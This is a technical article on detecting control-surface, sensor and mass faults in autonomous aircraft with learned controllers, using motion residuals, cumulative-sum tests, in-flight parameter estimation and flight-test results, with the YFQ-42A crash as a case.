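# Detecting that an autonomous aircraft has left its trained flight envelope without using perception, and reverting to a safe state

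## What the trained envelope is and which signals can reveal that an aircraft has left it

Some autonomous aircraft now fly under a learned controller, a control function (usually a neural network) produced by training on data or in a simulator rather than by explicit design. Such a controller is dependable only in conditions like those it was trained in. Engineers can watch for unfamiliar scenes through the perception channel, meaning cameras, lidar, radar and the software that interprets them. But many problems start on the aircraft itself, such as a jammed control surface, a weakened motor or a load heavier than the software assumes, and the view outside may still look normal. Detecting these problems requires measurements of the aircraft's own motion and machinery. To survive them, the aircraft also needs a second, simpler controller that can bring it to a condition it can hold, or end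 in, without unacceptable harm.

### The YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet that General Atomics builds for the U.S. Air Force to fly alongside crewed fighters, crashed shortly after takeoff from an airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued the same day, gave no cause. Just over six weeks later, the company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributed the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". General Atomics changed the software, and after a joint review with the Air Force the type was flying again on 20 May, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026). The Air Force has since ordered it into production, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From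 Its Weapons Bay* (Rogoway, 2026).

The company's president, David Alexander, gives the fullest technical account in an interview with Trimble (2026), *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The fault lay in a new autopilot for hard manoeuvring, which had flown about 43 times, compared with close to 700,000 sorties for the company's standard autopilot. Trimble describes the new one as a "non-linear inversion" autopilot. In flight control, inversion generally means that the controller uses a model of the aircraft to calculate the command that should produce a desired acceleration. An error in the model therefore affects every command. If the model has mass m̂ and the aircraft has mass m, a request for acceleration a produces (m̂/m)·a, ignoring gravity, so if the model's mass is 10 per cent too low, the acceleration is too. A wrong centre of gravity is worse because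 it affects rotation. On a 1,000-kilogram aircraft in level flight (a round figure, not the YFQ-42A's mass), a centre of gravity ten centimetres aft of where the model assumes adds a nose-up moment of about 980 newton-metres that the model does not account for.

In its two statements and the interview, General Atomics did not give the size of the error, explain how the miscalculation arose, describe what the motion sensors recorded, or say whether any warning preceded the impact. It also never described the autopilot as learned. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) distinguishes the autopilot, which handles the basics of flying, from the "AI pilot" software that Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing to direct it. The crash is therefore an example of a controller with a wrong model of the aircraft,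 not evidence about neural networks. A learned controller can have the same error, but it is harder to inspect because training builds assumptions about mass and balance into the network's weights, where engineers cannot look them up.

### The flight envelope and the trained envelope

A compact way to write the control loop is

x′ = f(x, u, θ)

where x is the state of the aircraft (position, velocity, attitude, rotation rates), u is the command, θ stands for the vehicle's properties, such as mass, balance and the effectiveness of each control surface, and x′ is the state one control step later. The controller closes the loop by choosing the next u from measurements of x′. General Atomics' explanation puts the YFQ-42A error in the autopilot's value of θ.

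For a fixed-wing aircraft engineers know the form of f well. Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for a simulated version of a small propeller aircraft, the CZ-150, with these equations for its velocity v and rotation rate ω, both in axes fixed to the aircraft:

v̇ = v × ω + g + F/m

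ω̇ = J⁻¹(Jω × ω + M)

Here g is gravity in the same axes, m the mass and J the inertia matrix. The force F and the moment M grow with the square of airspeed and also depend on the angle at which the air meets the aircraft, its rotation and the positions of its control surfaces. Mass and inertia appear explicitly in the equations, while surface effectiveness is contained in F and M. Wind enters through the airspeed, so a gust can alter the motion without changing θ, and a good monitor has to tolerate such changes.

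An aircraft's flight envelope is the set of speeds, altitudes, attitudes and loads within which the airframe flies safely. The trained envelope is the set of states, commands and vehicle dynamics that its controller's training data or simulation covered. For Marquis and Farhood's controller, this set is unusually easy to specify. The reference paths combine straight flight with turns of 50 or 83 metres radius, climbing or descending at up to 12 degrees, at a nominal 21 metres per second. Steady wind blows at 3 to 5 metres per second from any direction, with added gusts, and the aerodynamic coefficients vary within set bounds. Training includes episodes with no failure and episodes in which a single surface (left aileron, right aileron or rudder) sticks at zero or at a quarter or half of its travel in either direction.

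A stuck elevator and a heavier payload are both outside that set, the latter because training does not vary mass. Two surfaces stuck at once are also outside it, even if each fault alone is inside. The trained envelope is a set of combinations, so describing it as a separate range for each variable would make it look larger than it is. This matters for any aircraft on which one actuator fault can cause another.

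Neither envelope need contain the other. A simulator can put a controller through stalls that nobody would fly on purpose, and much safe flight never appears in training. The two envelopes interact through θ, because stall speed rises with the square root of weight. An aircraft 21 per cent heavier than planned stalls at a speed 10 per cent higher. Alexander told Trimble that the YFQ-42A protects itself by limiting commands and scaling those limits with speed. Limits computed for the wrong weight will not match the aircraft's actual safe envelope.

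Finding where the trained envelope ends partly requires testing. Marquis and Farhood tested their controllers on stuck positions between the training values, and all of them handled these faults. They then tested a fault absent from training, which they call flutter, in which the stuck position jumps about for one to ten seconds within 20 per cent of full travel around a central value. With rudder flutter, the ordinary network's peak path error averaged 79 metres, compared with 12 metres for a rudder stuck in one place, and its worst peak error rose from 37 metres to 160. Two other designs, in which an auxiliary network adjusts the main one according to the fault, kept their average peak error at about 20 metres and their worst below 30. Every controller received a correct description of the fault throughout, so ignorance of the fault cannot explain the difference. These results come from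 simulation, and there have been no flight tests yet. But the designs shared one training setup and had quite different margins beyond it, which suggests that a monitor should measure whether the controller still performs adequately, for which distance from the training data is only a proxy.

### Unfamiliar states, changed dynamics, and both at once

An aircraft can leave the trained envelope through x, through θ, or through both.

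Suppose a violent gust rolls a healthy aircraft onto its back, and training never included inverted flight. Because the aircraft's dynamics are unchanged, a sound physical model still predicts the next state correctly. A monitor that looks only for prediction errors may therefore raise no alarm while the network issues commands that its training doesn't support. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a score meant to detect such cases. It uses the average and spread of state-and-command pairs in normal operation to measure how far the current pair lies from them. They tested it on simulated landers, walking machines and a video game, but not on aircraft. If the prediction model is learned instead, it may well err in inverted flight simply because it lacks data, and a monitor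 would then report a change in the aircraft when nothing had changed.

Changed dynamics in a familiar state are harder to spot. On the CZ-150, for example, one command drives both ailerons, and in Marquis and Farhood's model the roll moment depends on their average deflection. If the right aileron jams at an angle c while the left still follows the command δ, the average becomes ½(δ + c). Each degree of command then produces half the roll moment it used to, and the aircraft rolls even at zero command. A competent controller cancels this roll by holding δ at −c, and the aircraft can then fly straight and level at its usual speed. This correction hides the fault from a snapshot of speed, attitude and rotation. Yet if c is half of full travel, only a quarter of the original authority remains in the direction that opposes the jam, and the next strong gust may use it up. If the controller trained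 only on a healthy aircraft, the jam has taken the aircraft outside the trained envelope.

Machine-learning researchers call the task of finding such changes out-of-distribution dynamics detection, a name from Danesh and Fern's *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021). *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) formally distinguishes sensory anomalies, which change what the controller observes but not the dynamics, from semantic anomalies, which change the probability of the next state given the present state and action. Evidence of a semantic anomaly therefore has to involve the state, the action and the next state. Mittag and colleagues give this reason for scoring transitions instead of single observations.

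The change can also come from the air around the aircraft, and it then enters the control loop at the same point as a fault in the vehicle. *Neural-ESO* (2026) reports a landing experiment in which a slope beside the landing zone altered the cushion of air under the aircraft. A controller with a network trained over normal ground oscillated more and settled further from its target than before. The benchmark *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which Mittag and colleagues also used, imitates a sudden change of mass, friction or actuator gain by multiplying every step-to-step change of state by a constant. A harder version applies the multiplication only when the controller issues one particular command. The equivalent in flight would be a rudder fault that has no effect until the controller uses the rudder. The amount of control movement available to expose a fault is called excitation, and there is very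 little of it in smooth cruise.

By the end of an accident, an aircraft has usually made both departures. In May 2026 a crewed U.S. Air Force trainer, a T-38C, crashed in Alabama. According to AVweb's *Missed Maintenance Check Cited in T-38 Accident*, investigators found that a loose actuator attachment had let the horizontal stabilisers flutter (a self-feeding aerodynamic vibration) until both tore off. The crew heard a loud noise and felt severe vibration before the aircraft went into an uncontrolled descent. The dynamics changed before the aircraft entered an unfamiliar state, so a monitor that responds only to unfamiliar attitudes and speeds would have responded only during the descent, when there were no horizontal stabilisers left for any controller to use.

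### Signals from the aircraft itself

Non-perception signals are measurements of the aircraft's motion, the air around it, its actuators and motors, and its controller's commands. The rates below are rough figures for small uncrewed aircraft and vary widely between autopilots.

| Signal | What it measures | Typical rate | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometers | Force per unit mass, apart from gravity, on three axes | 100–1,000 Hz | Bias that drifts with temperature; vibration that masks slow changes |
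| Gyroscopes | Rotation rates about three axes | 100 Hz to several kHz | Drifting bias; saturation in a fast spin |
| Pitot tube and static port | Pressures that give airspeed and altitude | 10–100 Hz | Blockage by ice, water or insects; leaks |
| Angle-of-attack and sideslip vanes | Direction of the oncoming air | 10–100 Hz | Jamming; a constant bias from a bent or misaligned vane |
| Actuator position sensors | Deflection of a surface or of the servo that drives it | 50–400 Hz | Normal readings from the servo side of a broken linkage |
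| Rotor or propeller speed | Revolutions per second | 10–500 Hz | Missed pulses; lost telemetry |
| Motor current and voltage | Electrical load on each motor | 10–500 Hz | Offset drift; switching noise |
| Commands | What the controller requested | The control rate, 25–500 Hz | Timing errors; no information about what the actuator did |

Almost none of these signals is conclusive alone. In steady level flight, for example, an overloaded aircraft's accelerometers read one g, as they would at the correct load, because lift still equals weight. Its airspeed can be normal too, but it needs a higher angle of attack to produce the extra lift and more power to hold speed. To find the mass, a monitor has to calculate the expected force from airspeed and angle of attack, then divide it by the measured force per unit mass. Most detection methods start from a residual, which is the difference between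 the motion a model predicts and the motion measured.

Commands are the easiest signal in the table to obtain and perhaps the most useful. In the aileron example the motion looks ordinary, and the standing command of −c reveals the jam. The actuator's measured position helps narrow down the cause. If the surface does not follow the command, the actuator or its linkage is at fault. If it follows and the aircraft responds weakly, as it might with ice or a missing piece of surface, the aerodynamics have changed. Many small aircraft lack that second measurement. The CZ-150's available measurements include no surface positions, and Marquis and Farhood assume that a diagnosis module supplies the fault description, though they note that an estimator using state and control history could replace it. With commands alone, as in Mittag and colleagues' experiments, an actuator that does not follow its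 commands looks the same as a change in the aircraft's dynamics.

Noise limits what can be detected from a single reading. Marquis and Farhood's simulated airspeed sensor has a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, nearly 10 per cent of the nominal speed. Aerodynamic force is proportional to the square of airspeed, so one reading leaves the expected force uncertain by about 19 per cent, enough to hide a 10 per cent loss of effectiveness. If the errors are independent, averaging the 25 readings from one second of their 25 Hz loop cuts the uncertainty to about 4 per cent, but it delays the alarm and does not remove a constant bias.

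### What an image monitor misses

Cameras are little help in detecting a jammed aileron. An image monitor compares the current image with those in the training data, and the horizon and runway look normal as long as the controller can hold the aircraft level despite the jam. When it no longer can, the horizon tilts, but it also tilts in every ordinary turn, and only the command distinguishes the two. A camera pointed at the wing could detect the jam if software had been trained to recognize it.

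*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a set of slides from Collins Aerospace, shows image and motion monitors used together on a taxiing aircraft. A network estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline using camera images. The team deliberately trained it poorly, using only morning scenes, and then ran it at four in the afternoon. One monitor checked whether the images resembled the training data. Others estimated the same distance from satellite navigation, inertial sensors or conventional image processing. This arrangement suits perception faults. Cofer lists four general places to attach a monitor: the network's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs and the state of the whole system. As he describes them, none of these monitors compares a command with the motion that follows, which is the comparison needed to detect a jammed control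 surface.

### Failures that monitor and controller share

Leaving cameras out removes one source of error. The monitor and the controller may still read the same faulty instrument.

A pitot tube that ice has sealed completely traps the pressure inside it. As the aircraft climbs, the outside pressure falls and the difference grows, so the indicated airspeed rises even if the real airspeed doesn't. A controller that holds airspeed responds by slowing the aircraft towards a stall. In Nasvytis and colleagues' terms, this begins as a sensory anomaly, but the control loop soon puts the aircraft in an unfamiliar state. A monitor that uses the same airspeed reading overestimates the force each control surface should produce, so it reports a loss of effectiveness, meaning less force for the same command. It may therefore raise an alarm for the wrong reason and hand over to a backup that relies on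 the same false airspeed.

A biased angle-of-attack vane can mimic the error behind the YFQ-42A crash. With textbook values (a lift coefficient of 0.5 in cruise, rising by 5 per radian of angle of attack), a vane that reads two degrees too high makes the expected lift 35 per cent too large. A monitor that estimates mass as above would then overestimate it by 35 per cent. Only a measurement with a different physical basis can distinguish a biased vane from an overweight aircraft. For instance, in wings-level flight and still air, subtracting the flight-path angle from the pitch angle gives the angle of attack without the vane.

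Power loss is the most far-reaching shared failure, because a sagging supply can slow the servos, corrupt the sensors and stop the monitoring computer at the same time. An F-16C crashed in South Korea in 2023 after partially losing power (Cohen, 2024, *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*). Software can also make monitors depend on one another. In Cofer's design, the vision estimate resets the satellite-based one, and either can initialise the inertial one, so a bad visual fix could spread to monitors that have no camera.

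### From signal to safe state

A detection system turns these signals into a running score of how far the aircraft's behaviour has departed from normal. Mittag and colleagues write the score at time t as S_t and raise an alarm when it reaches a threshold h, which they set using separate runs without faults. The alarm passes control from the learned controller to a simpler, separately verified fallback controller. Engineers call this pairing of monitor and fallback run-time assurance. The fallback has to bring the aircraft to a safe state, which was easy to define on Cofer's taxiway because the system could order the aircraft to slow down or halt. In the air, the candidates are steady flight, a landing or a controlled termination, and an aircraft that has just taken off has little height or time to reach any of them.

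## Comparing measured motion with a physical model of the aircraft

A physical model of the healthy aircraft predicts how it will respond to each command, and that prediction can be compared with sensor measurements a moment later. If the measured motion keeps differing from the prediction, either the aircraft has changed or the model was wrong from the start. Either possibility matters for a learned controller, because its training often relied on a similar model.

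### From prediction to alarm

At every control step, the monitor uses the equations of motion to predict the next measurement from the measured state and the current command. It subtracts this prediction from the actual measurement to get the residual r. It then divides r by σ, the standard deviation that sensor noise and ordinary turbulence produce in the residual of a healthy aircraft, which puts accelerations, rotation rates and airspeeds on one scale. Finally, it accumulates these scaled residuals over time and compares the total with a limit.

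Many aircraft already carry software that does the first part of this. A Kalman filter, a common algorithm for estimating position, speed and attitude from noisy sensors, predicts each set of measurements before it arrives and then corrects its estimate. Engineers call the difference between measurement and prediction the innovation, ν. The filter also calculates V, the covariance that ν should have if the model is right. The innovation test computes

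q = νᵀV⁻¹ν

For one sensor, q is the square of the ratio of ν, the difference between the measured and predicted values, to its standard deviation. For three sensors with Gaussian noise, q should exceed 7.8 only 5 per cent of the time, so a run of values above 7.8 means the model no longer fits the aircraft or a sensor has failed.

A filter can pass this test while the aircraft is failing. *Active Fault Tolerant Flight Control System Design* (2016) simulated an aircraft losing 50, 70 or 90 per cent of its power, yet the innovations in airspeed, downward velocity and pitch angle stayed well within two standard deviations. The filter was also estimating thrust, so it accounted for the loss by lowering that estimate, and its other predictions stayed good. It diverged only in the 90 per cent case, once the aircraft had too little power to stay in the air. A monitor that uses a filter like this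 has to check the estimated thrust to detect the failure.

The innovation test also treats each sample separately, so it is poor at catching an error that is small but persistent. The cumulative-sum test keeps a running total instead:

S = max(0, S + r/σ − k), with an alarm when S is above h

Each step subtracts the allowance k. On a healthy aircraft r averages zero, so S drifts down and stays near zero. The max keeps S from going negative, which would delay a later alarm. If a fault pushes the average of r above kσ, S climbs. This version responds only to positive residuals, so a monitor normally runs a second sum with −r/σ.

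### A worked example: half the aileron effectiveness lost

Take an aircraft whose roll acceleration is

ṗ = −2p + 10δ

where p is the roll rate in radians per second and δ the aileron deflection in radians. The −2 is a stability derivative: it describes how strongly the aircraft's own rolling motion produces a moment that opposes it. The 10 is the control effectiveness of the ailerons. The monitor runs at 50 Hz with σ = 0.25 rad/s², k = 1 and h = 5. That σ is realistic for a small aircraft. The gyroscopes in Marquis and Farhood's simulation have a noise of 0.01 rad/s, and subtracting successive readings 0.04 seconds apart would give an acceleration noise of about 0.35 rad/s².

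Now the ailerons lose half their effectiveness, so the true acceleration becomes −2p + 5δ. The monitor puts the measured roll rate into its prediction, so the damping terms cancel:

r = (−2p + 5δ) − (−2p + 10δ) = −5δ

At δ = 0.1 rad (just under 6 degrees), the residual is −0.5 rad/s², or 2σ in magnitude. The sum for negative residuals grows by an average of 1 per sample (2 added, 1 subtracted) and reaches the limit after about 5 samples, or 0.1 seconds.

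At δ = 0.01 the residual is only 0.2σ, so the sum loses 0.8 per sample on average and keeps falling back to zero. Noise will still eventually push it over the limit. If the noise is Gaussian and independent from one sample to the next, this takes roughly five minutes on average. The same sum gives a false alarm about every 40 minutes on a healthy aircraft, so such an alarm is weak evidence of a problem with the ailerons. With these settings, the sum tends to climb only when the deflection exceeds 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees.

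The sign of the residual also depends on the command. If the aircraft rolls left and then right, r is positive and then negative, so each sum shrinks while the other grows. Multiplying r by the sign of δ before adding it prevents this.

If the designer chose a smaller k, such as 0.1, and set h to about 37, the false-alarm rate would stay the same and the alarm at δ = 0.01 would come after about seven seconds. But any constant model error larger than 0.1σ, or 0.025 rad/s², would then make the sum climb on a healthy aircraft. At a roll rate of 0.5 rad/s, a 10 per cent error in the damping coefficient produces an error four times as large as that. Model accuracy therefore limits the detection of small faults, and collecting more samples doesn't help.

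### Correlated noise and filtering

The 0.1-second delay is based on the assumption that the noise in each sample is independent. Real residuals tend to stay high or low for a while because gusts persist and a simple model omits some of the aircraft's behaviour. Hansen and Blanke (2013), in *Control Surface Fault Diagnosis with Specified Detection Probability*, found strong correlation between successive residuals from the Banshee, a delta-wing target drone, and attributed this to their low-order model. They whitened the residuals by using the previous five values to predict each new one and keeping only the prediction error.

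Whitening brings the noise closer to what the test assumes, but it also removes much of a constant fault, because a constant fault is predictable. Suppose successive noise values in the aileron example have a correlation of 0.9. Whitening then subtracts 0.9 times the previous residual from each new one. A steady shift of 2σ shrinks to 0.2σ, while the noise shrinks only to 0.44σ. The shift is now less than half the noise, and with k = 1 the alarm is no longer reliable even at δ = 0.1. Retuning k and h for the smaller shift restores the alarm at the same false-alarm rate, but the alarm then takes more than a second to trigger.

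The noise may not be Gaussian either. Hansen and Blanke's whitened residuals fitted a Laplace distribution, in which extreme values are much more common. For example, a reading more than 4.5 standard deviations from the mean is about 250 times as likely as under a Gaussian with the same spread.

Filtering also adds a delay. Few aircraft measure roll acceleration directly, so the monitor has to difference the gyroscope readings, which amplifies vibration. In *Fast Fault Detection on a Quadrotor using Onboard Sensors*, Strack van Schijndel, Sun and de Visser (2021) dealt with rotor vibration at about 50 to 200 Hz by using a second-order low-pass filter with a natural frequency of 50 rad/s and a damping ratio of 0.55. This filter delays slow signals by about 22 milliseconds. They passed the rotor speeds and accelerometer readings through the same filter so that the prediction would not run ahead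 of the measurement and produce a residual during every quick manoeuvre.

### Excitation and deliberate test inputs

In the example, the residual is −5δ, so even a badly damaged aileron shows no fault while it is not deflected. The absence of an alarm in smooth cruise is therefore weak evidence that the controls work. The fault becomes detectable in the first strong gust or hard turn, which is also when the aircraft needs the missing control. Designers often make this problem worse by training controllers to fly smoothly. Marquis and Farhood's training reward, for instance, penalises rapid changes of command.

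One remedy is to move the controls on purpose. Grauer's *Aircraft Fault Detection Using Real-Time Frequency Response Estimation* describes NASA's 2015 test of this method on the Bat-4, a small uncrewed propeller aircraft. For 40 seconds, a computer added small oscillations to the pilot's stick and pedal inputs, each about 10 per cent of the available travel. Each input combined 15 sine waves between 0.05 and 1.525 Hz. No two inputs shared a frequency, so the software could separate their effects even though all three controls moved at once. The software then divided the aircraft's response by the input at each frequency. Test cases included a tail surface stuck at its normal setting and an added delay in the command path. The real-time results agreed well with a slower analysis after the flight.

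The software used a sliding window of the last 20 seconds of data, so the estimate mixes old and new behaviour for up to 20 seconds after a fault. That is far too long for an aircraft that has just taken off. NASA also looked for the shortest and smallest inputs that would still give accurate estimates. According to Tech Briefs, engineers tested small, medium and large oscillations on a modified F-15 fighter, in 15-second manoeuvres at subsonic, transonic and supersonic speeds.

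In the aileron example, a test input of 0.1 radians at 1 Hz rocks the healthy aircraft by only about 1.4 degrees either side of level, yet it would reveal the loss of half the aileron's effectiveness within one cycle. But the servo has to reach 36 degrees per second, and it wears faster if it does this throughout a flight. The motion also adds drag, disturbs cameras and other payloads, and can set off vibration in a flexible wing.

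A test input uses a larger share of the remaining control on a damaged aircraft. On the CZ-150 with one aileron jammed at half of full travel, for example, a test input of 10 per cent of full travel uses a fifth of the command range left for opposing the jam.

Feedback control also complicates the test, because the controller will treat the test motion as a disturbance and try to cancel it. The Bat-4 flew without automatic feedback control, and its pilot was told to touch the controls as little as possible during the test, but an autonomous aircraft can't do without its controller. If the controller is learned, its training also has to include the test inputs, or the test may take the aircraft outside the trained envelope. A sensible compromise would be to apply a short input when the aircraft has height to spare, for example before it starts an approach to land.

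### Estimating control effectiveness in flight

A monitor can re-estimate the model's coefficients during flight instead of checking whether the old model still fits. In the aileron example, these coefficients are the damping, −2, and the control effectiveness, 10. If the estimated control effectiveness falls to 5, this shows both that something is wrong and that the aileron has lost half its effectiveness.

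The standard method is recursive least squares. Write the measured acceleration as y, the pair (p, δ) as φ and the current estimate of the two coefficients as θ̂. Each new sample gives an error and a correction:

e = y − φᵀθ̂

θ̂ ← θ̂ + Le

The gain L is large while the estimate is uncertain, and it shrinks as data accumulate. To follow changes, the algorithm multiplies the weight of old data by a factor slightly below 1 at each step. A factor of 0.98 at 50 Hz gives a memory of about one second.

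This method also needs excitation. With N independent samples, the uncertainty in the effectiveness is roughly σ/(√N |δ|), where |δ| is the typical size of the deflection. With one second of data and a typical deflection of 0.05 radians, the uncertainty is about 0.7, so a fall in effectiveness from 10 to 5 is easy to detect. At 0.01 radians the uncertainty is 3.5, and the same fall is barely detectable.

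The deflection must also vary independently of the roll rate. Suppose the controller opposes any roll, with δ = −Kp. Then ṗ = −(2 + 10K)p, and the data determine only the sum 2 + 10K. The monitor cannot distinguish lower effectiveness from lower damping, however long it waits. Turns that the mission requires, or test inputs, can make δ vary independently of p.

Estimation works better than a residual test when the change is gradual or when the next decision depends on the size of the change. A fallback controller requires an estimate of how much control remains, as does any calculation of which speeds and manoeuvres are still safe. An estimator can also include a constant term that absorbs a steady bias, which a residual test might mistake for a fault. For a sudden, severe failure of a control that is in use, a residual test is simpler and usually faster, because it doesn't have to wait for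 old data to lose its influence on an estimate.

The two also work in sequence. *An integrated interpretable control effectiveness learning and nonlinear control allocation methodology* (2026) describes a test in which a rudder sticks at a fixed deflection after 1.5 seconds. The software starts updating its model only when the residual, the difference between predicted and measured accelerations, grows past a threshold. It then shifts control to the healthy surfaces, and the aircraft follows its commands again after a short transient.

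Hansen and Blanke's model, by contrast, adapted continuously to small variations but stopped adapting when the residual changed abruptly, so that it would not learn the faulty aircraft's behavior as normal. The approaches differ because a controller needs the damaged aircraft's coefficients to keep it flying, whereas a monitor needs the healthy aircraft's coefficients as a reference.

Engineers have used in-flight estimation for decades. *Real-Time Parameter Estimation in the Frequency Domain* (Morelli, 1999) demonstrated a version on recorded flight data from a research F-18. Tech Briefs reports that estimation on the modified F-15 was meant to let the flight control system change its control laws after damage. The estimates can also be used directly for monitoring. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier system that re-estimated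 stability and control derivatives during test flights and called for an abort when they left set bounds.

*Aircraft System Identification Approach for Control Surface Fault Diagnosis* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, compared five real-time estimators on flight data from a small aircraft with an artificially stuck left aileron. The estimated effectiveness of that aileron immediately moved towards zero, while the estimates for healthy controls stayed near normal. Test inputs were moving the controls throughout, so the result doesn't show how well the estimators would work in cruise, when the controls move little.

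### Two sets of flight tests

The fastest detection results come from quadrotors. Strack van Schijndel and colleagues gave each rotor an effectiveness factor, from 1 when healthy to 0 when it produces no thrust, and used a Kalman filter to estimate all four. The monitor declared a failure when the probability that a factor had dropped below 0.25 exceeded 0.9. They made a small commercial quadrotor throw off a propeller 26 times in 33 flights, some of which were in a wind tunnel at up to 10 metres per second. When they ran the recorded data through the monitor, it detected every failure and raised no false alarms, with 95 per cent of the delays between 28 and 132 milliseconds.

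The conditions were favourable because the loss was complete every time and a rotor in hover is always producing thrust, whereas an aileron can be idle when it fails. Even so, the filter had to estimate four factors from only three measured accelerations, and its uncertainty grew whenever the quadrotor was barely manoeuvring.

Results for fixed-wing aircraft are more mixed. *Automatic Real-time Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer, 2019) tested a recursive least-squares monitor on an electric aircraft with a two-metre wingspan. During each flight, the monitor learned how the measured roll and pitch followed the commanded values, and it raised an alarm when a prediction error exceeded 4.5 standard deviations. The team triggered a failure through the autopilot during 17 of the 22 flights.

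| Failure | Flights | Average detection time (s) | Longest (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine off | 7 | 2.28 | 3.37 |
| Rudder stuck left or right | 3 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Elevator stuck at zero | 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| One or both ailerons stuck at zero | 4 | 3.31 | 5.6 |
| Rudder and ailerons stuck at zero | 1 | 3.48 | 3.48 |

The monitor was right on 19 of the 22 flights. It gave two false alarms and missed two failures, with one of each on the same flight, where the alarm came before the failure. The contrast between rudder and ailerons fits the point about excitation, because a rudder stuck to one side pushes the aircraft off course at once, while ailerons stuck at zero have no noticeable effect until the aircraft needs to roll. There were too few flights to be sure of that explanation.

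A monitor that learns its model in flight is easy to move from one aircraft to another. However, Keipour and colleagues' method needs at least eight seconds to settle, assumes that the aircraft has no faults during that time, and may miss gradual faults because the model adapts to them. If an aircraft took off with the wrong mass in its software, as the YFQ-42A did, such a monitor would learn the faulty behaviour as normal. Detecting an error present from the start requires a reference established before the flight.

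### Telling one fault from another

Suppose the aileron command in the example is 0.1 and the residual is −0.5. The ailerons may have lost half their effectiveness, or they may have jammed at 0.05 radians with full effectiveness, since 5 × 0.1 and 10 × 0.05 give the same acceleration. The monitor needs residuals from several different commands to distinguish the two faults. If the ailerons have lost half their effectiveness, the residual is −5δ, where δ is the command, so it is zero at zero command. If they have jammed at an angle c, the residual is 10c − 10δ. When the monitor plots residual against command, the slope gives the lost effectiveness and the value at zero command reveals the jam.

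An actuator position sensor can distinguish the two faults without waiting for the command to move through a range. In the jammed case, the sensor reads 0.05, which differs from the command but is consistent with the measured motion. In the damaged case, it reads 0.1, as commanded, but the ailerons produce only half the roll acceleration that the model predicts for that position.

| Cause | Position matches command? | Motion matches measured position? | Further evidence |
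|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed surface | No | Yes | Position stays fixed as the command changes |
| Damaged surface | Yes | No | Error grows in proportion to deflection |
| Linkage broken beyond the sensor | Yes | No | Almost no response to any deflection |
| Faulty position sensor | No | No | Motion still matches the command |
| Faulty gyroscope | Yes | No | Only the residuals that use that gyroscope change |
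| Gust | Yes | No | Error is brief and unrelated to deflection |
| Icing | Yes | No | Slow onset, with changes in lift and drag |

Position feedback identifies the jammed surface and the faulty position sensor. The other five causes produce the same pair of results, so the monitor has to separate them by their pattern over time, which adds delay. A gust that acts on the wing like an extra roll rate of 0.25 rad/s produces a roll acceleration of 0.5 rad/s², the same size as the aileron residual at δ = 0.1. The monitor can't tell the two apart after a tenth of a second, but after a few seconds of varied commands the gust has usually passed or its effect shows no relation to δ.

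Hansen and Blanke had to work without position sensors. The Banshee drone has only ailerons, elevators and a throttle, and they used three residuals: roll rate against aileron command, yaw rate against aileron command, and pitch rate against elevator command. An aileron fault disturbs both roll and yaw, while a faulty roll gyroscope disturbs only roll, so the monitor can tell these faults apart. An elevator fault and a faulty pitch gyroscope both disturb only the pitch residual. They classified this pattern as an elevator fault because experience with the drone showed that control surface faults were much more common. That assumption is reasonable for alerting a human operator, but it's riskier if the response is automatic, because a fallback that relies on the faulty gyroscope could make things worse.

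The data covered two real aileron faults. In the first, a linkage slipped in its gears and left the surface offset, but the drone kept flying, which would have left more time to act. The estimated probability of detecting this fault was 58 per cent. In the second, the drone lost aileron control completely, started to roll right while the autopilot was commanding a left roll, and crashed soon afterwards. The detection probability for this fault was 98 per cent.

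Icing is difficult to detect for a similar reason. It builds slowly enough for an adaptive model to adjust to it, and steady flight involves little of the maneuvering that would reveal weakened controls. Keipour and colleagues describe an earlier simulation study that tried three estimation methods for detecting ice. Only one worked, and it needed a good model of the aircraft and direct knowledge of how fast the aircraft's state was changing.

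Sensor faults can also look like the faults the monitor is meant to detect. On the Bat-4, friction in the shaft of one angle-of-attack vane made its readings lag behind the motion. This added phase lag to the frequency response, as a delay in the command path would. Grauer could identify the cause afterwards because the aircraft had a second vane on the other wing.

### Oscillation detection on Airbus airliners

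Airbus airliners in service use a residual monitor to detect a narrow fault, the oscillation of a control surface. An electronic fault or a mechanical breakage in the actuator's control loop can cause this oscillation, which puts extra loads on the structure. *A sliding mode observer approach to oscillatory fault detection in commercial aircraft* (Keijzer, Engelbrecht and colleagues, 2023), which has an Airbus co-author, describes the detector on the A380. The residual is the difference between the measured position of the surface and the position that a model of its hydraulic actuator predicts from the command. The detector counts oscillations in the residual and raises an alarm when there are enough of them within a sliding window. A newer method based on nonlinear filtering is certified and flies on the A350.

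One benefit of a more sensitive monitor is a lighter aircraft, because designers have to strengthen the structure against any oscillation that the monitor might miss or catch too late. When the monitor raises an alarm, the flight computer makes the suspect actuator passive, and a second actuator on the same surface takes over. A false alarm therefore leaves the airliner with less redundancy but full control, which is much easier to accept than replacing the controller of a small drone.

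Keijzer and colleagues also tested a new detector, which calculates an upper and a lower bound on an estimation error from known limits on quantities such as hydraulic pressure and aerodynamic load. When the lower bound rises above the upper one, no healthy actuator within those limits could have produced the data, so the detector raises an alarm. It gave no false alarms in 96,000 simulations or in three recordings of healthy flight lasting 109 minutes in total. At frequencies above 3 Hz, the A380 method needed oscillations two to three times as large to detect them equally fast. The recordings contained no faults, so the evidence on missed detections comes only from simulation. The guarantee against false alarms holds only while the real actuator stays within the assumed limits.

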